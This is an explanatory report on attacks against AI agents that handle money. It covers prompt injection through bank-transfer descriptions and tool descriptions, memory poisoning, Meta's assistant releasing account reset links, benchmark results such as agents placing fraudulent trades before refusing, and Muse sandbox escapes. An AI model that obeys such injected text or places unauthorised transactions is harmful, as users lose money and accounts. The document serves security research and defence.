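ElizaOS's creator, Shaw Walters, replied that operators can require validation and authentication before an agent pays, according to Tech Brew's *AI agents may be vulnerable to financial attacks*. Patlan answered that checking the user's role does not help, because when the rightful owner orders a transfer, the false memory makes the agent send the money to the attacker.

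Patlan is right about checks on who is asking, but a check on where the money is going could stop the attack. His paper suggests a fixed list of approved recipients, or confirmation through a separate channel such as the user's phone. The researchers find both too restrictive for automated trading and would rather train models to behave like responsible financial professionals. Household payments go mostly to the same few recipients, so a list would inconvenience a bank customer much less than it would a crypto trader.

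### Simulated brokerage and payment accounts

In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built working imitations of more than 50 services, including PayPal and Robinhood. After each attack, a program inspected the simulated service to determine whether the attack had succeeded, for example by checking whether an unauthorised payment had gone through.

An automated attacker developed each attack against an agent running GPT-5.1, revising the attack up to ten times. The researchers then replayed the successful attacks on other agents. The table shows some of the results for finance, where the user was innocent and the attack came from a third party. Each row names the model and its harness. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent, and Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent.

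| Model and harness | Ordinary finance tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 97.1% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 94.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenClaw | 92.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI's developer kit | 96.6% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI's developer kit | 97.7% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google's developer kit | 95.1% | 60.0% |

The most resistant agent was about as useful for ordinary work as the others. The harness also mattered, since GPT-5.2 was considerably safer in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's own kit. The comparison may be unfair to OpenAI, because the attacker had practised on one of its models. Claude never faced attacks designed for it, so its 0.6% does not show how it would perform against an adaptive attacker.

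Attacks succeeded most often when they changed a detail of something the user had requested. Across nine combinations of model and harness, attempts to inflate the size of a trade succeeded 40.7% of the time on average, and attempts to swap a purchase for a sale, or the reverse, succeeded 38.5% of the time. Attempts to sell everything and send the money to the attacker succeeded only 3.2% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the details of each action with the user's original request. A spending limit would reduce the damage from an inflated order, but it wouldn't prevent the agent from selling shares instead of buying them.

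The source of the hostile text made an even bigger difference. In OpenAI's kit, GPT models followed 1% to 4% of attacks that came only through content such as web pages, but 47% to 55% of those hidden in tool descriptions, which are an agent's instructions for using a tool. Models tend to treat these descriptions as official documentation. An overall rate of 40.4% therefore overstates the danger for someone who connects only their bank's official tool and understates it for someone who installs tools from strangers.

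Some attacks did harm even though they counted as failures. In a separate set of 200 attacks, the attacker was the user, who asked the agent to commit fraud. GPT-5.2, running in OpenAI's kit, withstood 97 of them by the researchers' criteria, but in about a quarter of those it took harmful actions first. In one case it placed six trades before refusing to continue. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out that a later call to the model cannot undo an order the agent has already placed. A useful payment test should therefore report any money moved, even if the attacker didn't achieve the whole goal.

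### From a simulation to a product

Simulations let researchers repeat irreversible transactions hundreds of times without hurting anyone. Researchers can also use them to find weaknesses in a design, as with AP2, and to compare models under identical conditions. Of these studies, only the one on ElizaOS moved real money, which came from the researchers' own bot.

None of the three papers shows how often customers of a real product would lose money. A bank might block a suspicious transfer, and the agent's maker might run classifiers that the researchers didn't have. A real agent may also have more tools and a longer memory than the simulated one, which would give attackers more to exploit. The maker could resolve much of this uncertainty by running the same attacks on its finished product, with test accounts, and publishing which safeguard stopped each one.

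Simulated attacks also sometimes fail because the agent isn't capable enough to carry them out. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a benchmark in which injections on realistic web pages partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, although the agents often failed to finish the attacker's task. The paper predicts that agents will finish more of these tasks as they become more capable. Even now, an agent's limited ability is poor protection. In the DecodingTrust finance tests, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B completed only 12.8% of its ordinary tasks but carried out 33.6% of the third-party attacks, because placing one wrong trade is much easier than reviewing a portfolio.

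## Bunq's banking assistant and Meta's support agent: flaws found by testers and by thieves

Two cases from 2026 involve agents that were already serving customers: Finn, the assistant in the Dutch digital bank Bunq's app, and the AI support assistant that Meta added to Facebook and Instagram, which is a different product from Meta's personal agent. In both cases, the company that held the accounts also ran the agent, so customers didn't have to connect anything or share a password. A security firm found the flaw in Finn, while thieves found the flaw in Meta's assistant and used it to get into as many as 20,000 Instagram accounts.

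### A bank transfer that carried instructions

Bunq has more than 20 million customers. Its assistant, Finn, answers their questions about spending. According to Mastercard, this includes spending from accounts they have linked at other banks. CX Today's *How bunq’s Finn Evolved From AI Search to a Multilingual Financial Assistant* gives Bunq's own figure that Finn handles around 97% of support activity. Finn passes harder requests to human specialists.

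In April 2026, *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) described how a stranger could steer the assistant, Finn, through an indirect prompt injection delivered by bank transfer. Vissers and Van hamme lead Blue41, a security company that came out of a research unit at the Belgian university KU Leuven. The attacker sends the victim a cent or two and writes instructions in the description field. The instructions have no effect until the customer asks Finn an ordinary question, such as what their recent transactions were. Finn then fetches the transactions, including the attacker's text.

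In the demonstration, which cost €0.02, Finn showed the customer a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again. Blue41 does not report that Finn moved money or sent data to the attacker. If the customer followed the message to a false login page and typed in their details, the attacker could then try to enter the account, though a further check by the bank might still stop them.

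Such a message is more convincing than a phishing email because it appears inside the bank's app and can mention real transactions. Customers may also be less suspicious of it. A month before Blue41's post, Bunq published a survey headlined *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots* (2026).

In the Hacker News thread *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent*, a critic pointed out that the victim must receive an odd payment, ask about it and click a link. Vissers, writing as tvissers (2026), accepted that the attack was not a one-click account takeover, but replied that any question that makes Finn fetch recent transactions would work, even if it isn't about that payment. Another commenter noted that the bank could trace the sender, so a careful thief would need to send the money from someone else's account.

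Bunq had filters against injected instructions. They missed this attack because the text looked like an ordinary payment description and caused trouble only once Finn had read it alongside everything else. Anthropic's *bunq builds intelligent banking assistant Finn with Claude* says Bunq chose Claude for the assistant after comparing models. Claude models did best in Gray Swan's Arena, but Blue41 doesn't say which model Finn was using during the test, so we can't tell from this case how much a resistant model would have helped.

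### The repair, and who asked for the test

Blue41 says it discussed several repairs with Bunq and that the two companies then confirmed together that the flaw was gone. The options were to show the assistant fewer fields written by outsiders, separate data from instructions more clearly, restrict links and monitor the assistant for unusual answers. Blue41 doesn't say which Bunq adopted, and gives no dates for the report or the repair. Willison complained in the Hacker News thread about the missing details.

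Ordinary code can remove every link that doesn't lead to the bank's own pages, whereas monitoring may only reveal a bad answer after the assistant has written it. One commenter in tvissers's thread suggested keeping payment descriptions away from the model and having ordinary code add them to the screen afterwards. Another objected that an assistant can't list someone's grocery purchases without reading the descriptions.

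It is also unclear who initiated the test. Blue41 labelled its post a case study and shows Bunq's name on its home page, which suggests that the bank was a client. But Blue41 never says that Bunq commissioned the work. By 11 June, a day after the Hacker News discussion began, readers had noticed that the post was gone. Blue41's current version refers only to "a leading European bank".

Blue41 sells software that monitors AI agents. In its article, the company argues that filters are not enough and ends by inviting readers to book an introduction. One commenter called the article a thinly veiled advert that offered no proof. Unlike Brave's attack on Comet, Blue41's attack can't be repeated by outsiders, because the bank has changed the product.

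However, there is independent evidence that payment references can carry attacks. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes how a researcher tried out the new assistant at his company's business bank in July 2026. He got the assistant to repeat text that the bank's website then ran as code inside the logged-in session. The code could arrive in an invoice or in two one-cent transfers. His demonstration fetched only the user's email address, but he believes a second authentication step was the only remaining barrier to emptying the account. The version with transfers was less complete, because he repeated some of the attacker's instructions in his own question to the assistant.

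The bank first classified the flaw as one that could affect only the reporter's own session. After he explained further, the bank fixed it, two days after his original report, and he retested the fix within the hour. Nobody had invited him to test the assistant, but he needed an account at the bank, which most researchers wouldn't have.

### The Instagram account thefts

Meta launched its support assistant on 19 March 2026. RTÉ reported that it would help users with tasks such as resetting passwords. Meta (2026) also announced that month that other AI systems it was testing had found 5,000 scam attempts a day that targeted people's login details and that no review team had caught.

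People locked out of Instagram could ask Meta's assistant to email them a password reset link. The system should have rejected any email address that didn't match the one on the account, but Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the system failed to compare them. An attacker could name another person's account, give their own address and receive the link. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes a video in which the request takes a few short sentences.

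The attacker talked to the assistant directly and hid nothing, so this was not indirect prompt injection. But both agents had authority that a stranger lacked and used it on the stranger's word. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, and put the number of people affected at 20,225. Meta calls this an upper bound because some of the people who reset their passwords this way may have been the real owners. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) relays a New York Times figure of over 34,000, which includes accounts that the attackers affected without necessarily breaking into them. About 20,000 of the 34,000 were compromised, which fits the official number.

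The victims included the beauty retailer Sephora and a senior official of the US Space Force. Some thieves wanted short account names, which collectors buy. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the hackers claimed the names they had taken would resell for more than half a million dollars. Meta says it doesn't know what personal information, if any, the intruders saw.

Quartz (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that people on Telegram had been discussing the flaw since March, the month of the launch. It is not known whether anyone warned Meta. The company discovered the thefts on the day instructions began to spread widely, about six weeks after the date it gives for the breach.

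That same day, Meta switched off the recovery tool, cancelled unused reset links and made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity. It promised to add the missing check before bringing the tool back, and to review similar recovery systems. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported further hijackings a day after Meta had declared the problem resolved. It is unclear whether these show that the problem persisted, since the thieves may have reset some of those passwords earlier.

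The attack probably did not bypass two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to the owner's phone, although Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* says it did. Meta's letter says that attackers could log in only to accounts whose owners had not switched on two-factor authentication, and the hackers told their followers the same thing, according to Krebs on Security.

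### What the two cases can support

Meta says that the assistant "worked properly" and that the bug was in a separate piece of code. That makes little difference to someone who lost an account, but it makes the flaw easier to test for. Anyone who had entered the wrong email address in a trial run would have found it, and testers can confirm the repair by checking whether the system now compares the two addresses. By contrast, a successful retest at Bunq, as with Comet, shows only that the testers' own attack no longer works.

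The two cases are weak evidence that testing prevents losses, even though Bunq's tested assistant caused no known losses and Meta's agent exposed thousands of people. Outsiders don't know how Meta tested its agent before launch, so it may have been tested too. Bunq's flaw was also harder to exploit. Stealing from a Bunq customer would have taken a payment, a question and a successful phishing page, whereas stealing an Instagram account took a short chat. Thieves might have ignored the Bunq flaw even if nobody had repaired it.

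Some harm at Bunq may have gone unnoticed, though none is known. A customer who lost money through a fake login page might never have connected the loss with something Finn wrote. The public record is also selective, because security firms prefer to publish tests that found something, and thieves don't disclose flaws they are still using.

The timing of Bunq's case weakens the argument that testing should come before access. Mastercard was already promoting Finn in 2024, so Bunq's customers had probably been using it for well over a year when Blue41 described the flaw. The case does show that an outside test can find a flaw in a working bank assistant that the bank's own filters miss. Meta's case is better evidence for separate controls, since two-factor authentication protected people from a flaw that neither they nor the company knew about.

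### FraudBench and its simulated callers

Pai and Xian (2026), in *FraudBench*, try to measure how often a bank's agent would give in to a fraudster, which two cases can't show. They use an invented bank with 125 fictional customers. The agent can search 698 internal policy documents and has 17 tools, for example to change contact details, reset a PIN or transfer money. A second language model, GPT-5.4 Nano, plays the caller from a script that covers what the caller wants, what the caller knows and how to pressure the agent. Pai and Xian avoided models with stronger safety training for this role because those models often refused to play a fraudster.

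The researchers wrote 150 scenarios by hand and used 107 of them. These consisted of nine for each of ten types of fraud and 17 longer "chained" attacks, in which the caller's earlier behaviour should affect the agent's decision. For example, an agent may normally let customers move money between their own accounts, but should refuse if the caller has just admitted that the money is someone else's payroll. The table shows how many attacks each agent resisted, overall and in four of the categories.

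| Model | All scenarios | Account takeover | Prompt injection | Money mule | Chained attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69 of 107 (64.5%) | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 9 of 17 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 62 of 107 (57.9%) | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 8 of 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57 of 107 (53.3%) | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 17 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 53 of 107 (49.5%) | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 17 |

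All four did worst against money mules, people who pass stolen money through their accounts. But a failure in FraudBench doesn't always mean that the caller got the money. An agent may also fail because it didn't recognise the sign of fraud, gave the wrong reason when it referred the case to a human, or didn't record what it did.

The grading can also be too generous. GPT-5.4 Nano both played the caller and judged the conversations, and no separate program checked what had happened to the accounts. Pai and Xian warn that such a judge may pass an agent that sounded careful but had already done something unsafe. They plan to add checks of the accounts.

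The researchers call the results preliminary for other reasons too. Each agent faced each scenario only once, and with 107 scenarios, each score has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. The gap between the best and worst agents is probably real, but the order of those in between could easily be due to chance. The test also included no honest callers, so an agent that turned everyone away might have scored well while being useless to a bank. The researchers plan to run four trials per scenario and include legitimate requests. Google, whose model ranked first, provided computing credits for the study.

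The scores in the table may overstate how well the agents resist attacks, because the researchers gave them the relevant policy documents. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the right policy itself, it resisted only 51.0% of attacks. An assistant at Bunq or any other bank would face the same problem, since it has to find the right rule while the caller waits.

Some of the failures would be fairly easy to prevent. FraudBench leaves it to the agent to verify callers before using its more powerful tools. A bank could instead use ordinary code to block any change to an email address or PIN until the caller is verified, which is roughly what Meta's recovery tool lacked. Money mules are harder to stop this way, because the caller may be the genuine customer and the transfer is a crime only because of where the money came from.

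## Meta's Muse: a bug bounty for an agent that can pay

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026, a little over three months after it discovered the Instagram thefts. Muse can shop, book travel, send emails and make payments. Meta's engineers expected attackers to hijack the language model sometimes, so they added controls that the model could not override. Researchers tested the product before and after the launch, and most of the serious flaws they found were in ordinary software, not in the model.

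### Two walls around the agent

Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, explains that every user gets a virtual machine, a simulated computer on Meta's servers with its own browser and storage, where Muse keeps working while the user is away. Muse connects to email, a calendar, Facebook, Instagram and even a car or a home. Meta built the standard connections with each provider, but Muse can also write its own for any service with a suitable interface. The connections Muse writes probably deserve more suspicion, because an agent that builds a tool has to rely on whatever documentation it finds, and attackers in the DecodingTrust tests were most successful when they hid instructions in a tool's description.

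The virtual machine separates each user from other users and from Meta's systems. Inside it, a second barrier separates the agent from its user's passwords. The agent and its tools run in what Sheasha calls a cell, which has its own files and a restricted network connection. Even the most powerful account in the cell has only ordinary rights outside it. The real credentials stay outside the cell, as do separate models and classifiers that inspect the main model's inputs and outputs. Anything the agent sends to the outside world must pass through a gatekeeper called Sentinel.

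The cell is a container, which provides weaker isolation than the virtual machine around it because it shares a kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of that machine. A program that exploits a flaw in the kernel can get out of its container. Meta reduced this risk by blocking some of the requests that programs in the cell can make to the kernel.

For payments, the agent uses stand-in tokens while the real card details stay in an encrypted vault, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi. When the agent tries to transfer money, buy something or send an email, Sentinel stops it and sends a confirmation prompt to the user's device. Punto Informatico's *Vulnerabilità 0-day trasforma Meta Muse in una backdoor* reports that Muse could not buy from Amazon.

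This is roughly the design that David C recommends, because even a completely fooled model has no card number to leak and cannot pay without approval. A tester can check part of it by trying every kind of payment and seeing whether the approval prompt appears. But the prompt protects users only if they read it and the attacker cannot reach Sentinel itself.

### How Meta tested Muse and what it pays for

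Meta's staff began using Muse in early 2026. They gave it access to their inboxes and calendars and let it run commands unattended, which Sheasha says "didn't always work out as planned". Meta also used AI agents to attack the product and invited selected security researchers to a private bug bounty, which it opened to everyone on launch day.

Meta reserves its maximum Muse reward, $300,000, for breaking through the outer wall and reaching its production services or internal networks, according to the payout page quoted in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026). A prompt injection that affects one user can earn up to $130,000.

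The second figure, up to $130,000 for hijacking one person's Muse, is high by Meta's earlier standards. The August 2026 version of Meta's *Payout guidelines* lists the same maximum for taking over a Facebook or Instagram account. For what appear to be Meta's older AI products, researchers could earn at most $20,000 for triggering dangerous actions or changing sensitive data, and $5,000 for "prompt smuggling".

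Researchers often get less than the maximum. Under the general guidelines, Meta's staff start from the top figure for a category and deduct for anything that makes the attack harder or less harmful. Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) gives examples from the company's advertising tools, where it deducts for prerequisites and for anything the victim has to do. Meta has sole discretion over the size of each deduction.

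Meta also bases rewards on the maximum impact that its own engineers find when they investigate, with a minimum of $500. A researcher who reports a small flaw can therefore stop there and still earn a large reward if the engineers discover that it leads to other people's accounts. This matters for an agent connected to money, because a researcher who tried to prove the full impact might have to enter a stranger's machine. OpenAI's bounty, by contrast, asks researchers to show that a hijack works at least half the time.

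Meta also promises not to sue researchers over good-faith or accidental breaches of its rules, and waives its terms of service where they conflict with the bounty. If someone else sues a researcher, Meta will make it known that the research was authorised, which might help in a dispute with a bank.

### Flaws found before the launch

The most expensive flaw so far did not involve language models. A researcher found it roughly four months before the launch, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*, which summarises a disclosure Meta made on 2 November. One of Muse's services trusted requests that carried a label added by another program on the same machine. Meta then moved the system and put a second program in front of the first, after which requests from outside carried the trusted label too.

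The victim did not have to do anything. The researcher could read conversations and access tokens on machines Meta employees were using to test Muse. Access tokens work like temporary passwords, so these could have opened some of the accounts those employees had connected. Meta shut the service down, fixed the flaw and stopped trusting requests merely because they seemed to come from inside. It has not disclosed how many machines were exposed, what the tokens allowed or whether it cancelled them. eWEEK reports no abuse.

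The next problem was with the isolation of virtual machines, and Meta was still working on it when the public got access. Koebler of 404 Media saw an internal post by three Meta executives describing "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes". KVM is the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. In an escape, a program breaks out of its virtual machine into the server underneath, from which it may reach other people's virtual machines. At least one of the flaws was related to a KVM weakness that had become public in July.

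An attacker would have needed only their own Muse account to use such a flaw. An anonymous Meta employee told Koebler that at least one flaw could have given an ordinary user access to sensitive internal databases. The issue reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Several teams worked nights and weekends to fix the flaws, reduce what Muse's agents could access and restrict which network addresses they could contact.

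The work began on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch, and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so it must have continued after the public had started connecting accounts. The anonymous employee described "half-baked protections being rushed out to enable the launch" and said many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. In the internal post, the executives confirm the rush and its cause, but the claim that the fixes were poor comes only from this employee. Koebler also notes that a security push before a major launch is not unusual.

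Meta's spokesperson told Koebler the company was "proud of the work we've done" to make Muse safe, secure and private. Koebler does not report that anyone outside Meta used the escapes.

### September: a Mac setting and a disputed severity rating

Meta released a Mac version of Muse on 18 September. Within about a week, Patrick Wardle, who founded the Mac security nonprofit Objective-See, disclosed a flaw in it. The app had an undocumented setting for the address of the server that transcribed the user's speech. Malicious software on the Mac could change that address to send the attacker the user's voice commands and a token for their Muse account.

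TechRadar's *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* lists three preconditions for the attack: the attacker already had a foothold on the Mac, the user dictated commands, and Muse was connected to something worth stealing from. With the token, the attacker could control the user's Muse. Wardle argued that a thief would no longer need to write elaborate software to steal from a Mac, because the assistant already had the permissions and could be used to steal instead.

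Meta quickly removed the option to change the address, which mattered because Wardle had published working code for the attack. David Singleton, of Meta's Superintelligence Labs, replied that the attack was local and that the hostile code would have to be on the Mac already, according to Punto Informatico. He is right that malware can do a great deal of damage on a Mac without Muse, but it normally reaches only what is on that Mac. A stolen Muse token also gives access to the accounts and devices that the user has connected to the agent. None of the reports mentions a victim.

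On 25 September The Information, a technology news site, reported another flaw, which a researcher had submitted through the bounty. It could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, including its emails and files. The user would have had to ask Muse to summarise or process a link to a hostile page, and then choose "allow" on a prompt that contained a security notice. Meta responded by making the warning clearer and more prominent.

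Meta initially rated the incident SEV-2. The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* calls this the third-highest of five levels, while Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%* calls it the second-highest. The difference may come from whether the scale starts at 0 or 1. Meta's spokesperson said the initial rating was a mistake and the company had lowered it to SEV-3.

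A lower rating is defensible, because the victim had to take two steps and saw a warning at the second. But the first step, asking for a summary, is something people do with agents every day, and it was the only step that Brave's attack on Comet required. The protection therefore depended on the "allow" prompt. Meta rewrote its warning, evidently because it thought users might not have understood it. Neither report says whether Meta also changed what happened after a user chose "allow". If it didn't, the flaw still affected anyone who ignored the new warning.

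### The awards Meta disclosed in November

Meta's disclosure of 2 November covered five awards, including the one for the authentication flaw.

| Award | What went wrong | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | A service trusted requests from outside | Conversations and tokens from employees' test machines |
| $90,000 | A hostile web page imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool | Actions that Muse's safeguards should have blocked |
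| $90,000 | Specially formatted text got past a filter | One-time passcodes in the user's email |
| $50,000 | A malicious Android app could load its own page inside a privileged part of Muse | Possibly the credentials held there |
| $1,000 | Someone with access to a Mac could abuse Muse's automatic updates | The ability to run code with the app's privileges |

Only the attack through the browsing tool clearly involved a failure of the model. Muse mistook the page's text for a report from its own tool. The safeguards around the model also failed by allowing the resulting actions. eWEEK does not specify what those actions were or whether they included a payment.

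Meta built the passcode filter to hide emailed login codes like the one Brave stole through Comet. A bank that sends codes by email would have depended on this filter without knowing it.

Meta says it has corrected all these flaws. It reports that its classifiers now detect the original browsing attack and 100 variations of it. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 100 independent attacks would still allow a true miss rate of up to about 3%. Variations on one trick are far from independent, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifiers detect other tricks. Meta published neither an independent check nor a false-positive rate (the share of harmless pages wrongly flagged), so outsiders can't tell whether the classifiers caught the attacks by flagging almost everything.

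### NebuSec breaks the inner wall

On 20 November the security firm NebuSec published the most complete attack on Muse so far. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that a hostile page could copy a user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server without triggering a prompt. The researchers then extended the attack to take control of the user's whole virtual machine.

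TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* outlines the stages. Muse uses a built-in browser to turn web pages into PDFs and other documents. When Muse exported the researchers' page, a flaw in that browser let them run their own code inside the cell. A weakness in how Sentinel handled outgoing requests then let them send the conversations out. Finally, they used a flaw in the Linux kernel to leave the cell, which let them reach the saved credentials and get past Sentinel's restrictions.

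The attack worked only if the user got Muse to open or export the hostile page, a small requirement for an agent that spends its time on the web. After that, it relied on flaws in ordinary software. It might have succeeded even if the model had ignored every instruction on the page, because the browser ran the page's code regardless of how the model interpreted the text. Contests such as the Arena wouldn't detect this weakness, since they measure only whether the model obeys such instructions.

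NebuSec's attack stayed on one user's machine and did not reach the underlying server or anyone else's data. For that user, though, it removed most of the protection that Meta had designed. An attacker who controlled the machine and could get past Sentinel could probably also have avoided the confirmation prompt for purchases, although neither report says that NebuSec tried to buy anything or open a bank account. The researchers could also change the stored memories, and the same weakness led to the misdirected payments in the ElizaOS experiments.

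The firm said that each of Muse's controls had worked as designed and that the attack still succeeded. The controls all depended on a browser and a kernel that had their own flaws. Meta did not write most of that code and has to fix it as others discover problems, so a test of Muse can go out of date even if Meta changes nothing.

NebuSec says Meta had fixed all the flaws before publication. Muse runs on Meta's servers, so the company could repair every user's machine without waiting for anyone to install an update. TechRadar found no reports of abuse. The Hacker News reports that Meta had not publicly confirmed the fixes, and that NebuSec doesn't say in its account whether anyone had accessed users' data before the fixes.

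### Leaks that needed no break-in

Two further problems exposed financial information without anyone hijacking the agent. Muse let people share a conversation through a link. In October the security firm Claroc showed that these links were easy to find, because each address contained the conversation's title and appeared in searchable records of internet addresses. Engadget's *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* reports that Claroc listed about 6,800 shared chats, including an application for a small-business loan and a bank's fraud alert with partial account details.

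Claroc told Meta in early October and received no answer, according to Punto Informatico's *Meta Muse svela dati personali nelle chat condivise*. Claroc then read Muse's documentation and concluded that the feature was working as intended. After the findings became public, Meta suspended sharing, and Claroc could no longer open a sample of the links. Most of the chats contained nothing sensitive, and their owners had chosen to share them. But a person who sends a link to an accountant doesn't expect strangers to find it. A bounty that pays for broken rules gives researchers little reason to look for harm in a feature that follows the rules. The Washington team's report to OpenAI ran into the same problem.

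Meta's own staff reported the other problem. In November, Lebanon24's *رسائل وأرصدة مصرفية لا تخص أصحابها.. خلل يلاحق ميوز التابع لـميتا* relayed a report, based on employees' internal posts, that Muse had shown them purchases they hadn't made and bank balances that weren't theirs. In one case, balances at two financial institutions appeared in a conversation about the weather and tides. Another employee received a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and said she had never given Muse access to other apps.

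Meta's spokesperson replied that employees use different versions of Muse from the public one, and that such testing exists to collect feedback and put safeguards in place. It is unclear from the posts whether the balances belonged to another person or the model made them up. Meta could find out by comparing the figures with its records. If they did belong to another person, one user's data had crossed into another's machine, which would be a serious leak.

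### What $1.2 million bought

By early November, Meta had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings out of more than 630 reports. The average award was about $18,750, but one award of $300,000 made up a quarter of the total, and awards for the other 63 findings averaged about $14,300. The five awards that Meta described total $531,000, which leaves about $669,000 for the other 59 findings, or about $11,300 each. No comparable details are public about those 59, which account for more than half of the money.

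Across all its products in 2024, Meta received nearly 10,000 reports, accepted nearly 600 and paid over $2.3 million.

| | All Meta products, 2024 | Muse, to early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports | About 6% | About 10% |
| Average award per valid report | About $3,800 | $18,750 |
| Average payment per report submitted | About $230 | About $1,900 |

The last row is a crude estimate of what a researcher can expect to earn from a report before knowing whether Meta will accept it. On that measure, Muse paid about eight times as much, which gives skilled researchers a good reason to choose it over the many other products they could test. Meta (2025) awarded just over $4 million for all its products that year, so it has already spent the equivalent of about 30% of a year's rewards on this one agent.

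The deductions shape what researchers look for. A way to take over a Mac user's copy of Muse through its updates earned $1,000, presumably because the attacker needed access to the computer first. The hijack through a web page earned $90,000, below the $130,000 maximum, so Meta probably made a deduction there too. It makes sense to pay most for attacks that need the least from the victim, because those spread furthest. But under this policy, a finding like Wardle's might have earned very little because the attack needed malware on the Mac, even though it would have given a thief control of the whole agent.

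The same flaws could be worth more to a criminal. A thief who used a hijack to take $50 from each victim would need 2,600 victims to match Meta's maximum bounty of $130,000. Lebanon24 puts Muse's downloads at more than ten million by November, so the thief would need about one victim for every 3,800 downloads. The bounty's category is for attacks that "affect one user", but a hostile page that hijacks one user at a time can do it to everyone who sends Muse there. No bounty can match what a thief could expect to steal from that many people. It doesn't always have to, because most researchers would prefer a legal reward to a larger criminal one, and a thief also has to launder the money and avoid arrest. A bounty mainly attracts people who wouldn't have become thieves, and it works if they find the flaw before a thief does.

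The totals also don't measure how hard Muse is to break. Sixty-four findings could come from 500 hours of work or 50,000. Failed attacks earn researchers nothing and don't appear in the figures unless somebody reports them. The Arena's organisers could publish success rates because they counted every attempt. If Meta asked participants to log their hours and failed attempts, and perhaps paid them a small fee for doing so, it could roughly estimate how much effort a successful attack takes.

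### Whether Meta launched too early

Meta's defenders can point out that the bounty worked as intended. A researcher found the most valuable flaw four months before the launch, when only employees' data was exposed. The flaw Wardle found was gone within days, and NebuSec says Meta fixed everything it reported. There is no public evidence that a criminal used any of these flaws. Some problems also become visible only when many people use a product. For example, nobody could have found the 6,800 exposed chats before users shared them.

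The argument that Meta launched Muse too early depends on what users had connected to it in the meantime. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that about 2.8 million people or devices had downloaded Muse after two weeks, according to The Straits Times. Engineers were still strengthening the outer wall during that period. NebuSec published its attack on the inner wall ten weeks after the launch, and some of those flaws may have been there from the first day. Anyone who trusted Meta's statement that the agent never sees real credentials was relying on a barrier that a web page could help to break.

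The dates of the 64 findings would help decide between the two views. If researchers reported most of them during the private bounty, outsiders had done a lot of testing before the public got access. If most came after 8 September, users were taking part in the test. eWEEK dates only the $300,000 flaw, and its totals don't separate the two periods.

The available evidence suggests that the bounty was good but that Meta opened Muse too widely and too soon. Meta could have kept the public bounty and its high rewards while it limited the number of users, as Anthropic did in its browser pilot, or switched off payments until the rush to repair the virtual machines was over. That would have delayed a popular product and might have delayed some of the later findings. But customers with real inboxes and cards bore the risk in September, and few of them could have known that the hardening work was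 unfinished. Some banks have blocked Muse rather than leave the choice to their customers.

Much of the reassuring evidence comes from Meta or from the researchers who found the flaws. Outsiders have not verified the classifiers' success against the 100 variations, and no third firm has published a retest of the NebuSec repairs. The absence of known abuse is also weak evidence. NebuSec's page could take a user's conversations without showing a prompt, so a victim would have had no reason to complain. Meta holds the server logs that might show whether anyone had done this before the repair, but it had not commented on NebuSec's work when The Hacker News reported it.

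## Banks that block outside agents, and who pays when an agent errs

By late October 2026, about six weeks after Muse's launch, several of the largest American banks had barred it and other outside agents from acting inside customer accounts. The banks publicly cited the general risk of outside agents, not test results for any particular one. Many also warned customers that anyone who still gave an agent access would be responsible for what it did.

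### What the banks did

Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, announced his bank's position on outside AI agents in a call with analysts on 13 October. "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them," he said (Pan, 2026, *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*). The bank confirmed that it already blocked agents that log in with a retail customer's password. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) reports that agents can still read balances through Plaid or a similar connector. They can't send money or pay bills, and the bank has set no date for changing that.

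Charles Schwab, a brokerage with $13.3 trillion in client assets, took a similar position the next day. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, later told Bloomberg that Schwab blocks the major agents ten to twenty times a week. According to Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*, he took the small number as a sign that people aren't ready to trust AI with their full accounts. But Schwab can count only the agents it recognises, so others may have got through.

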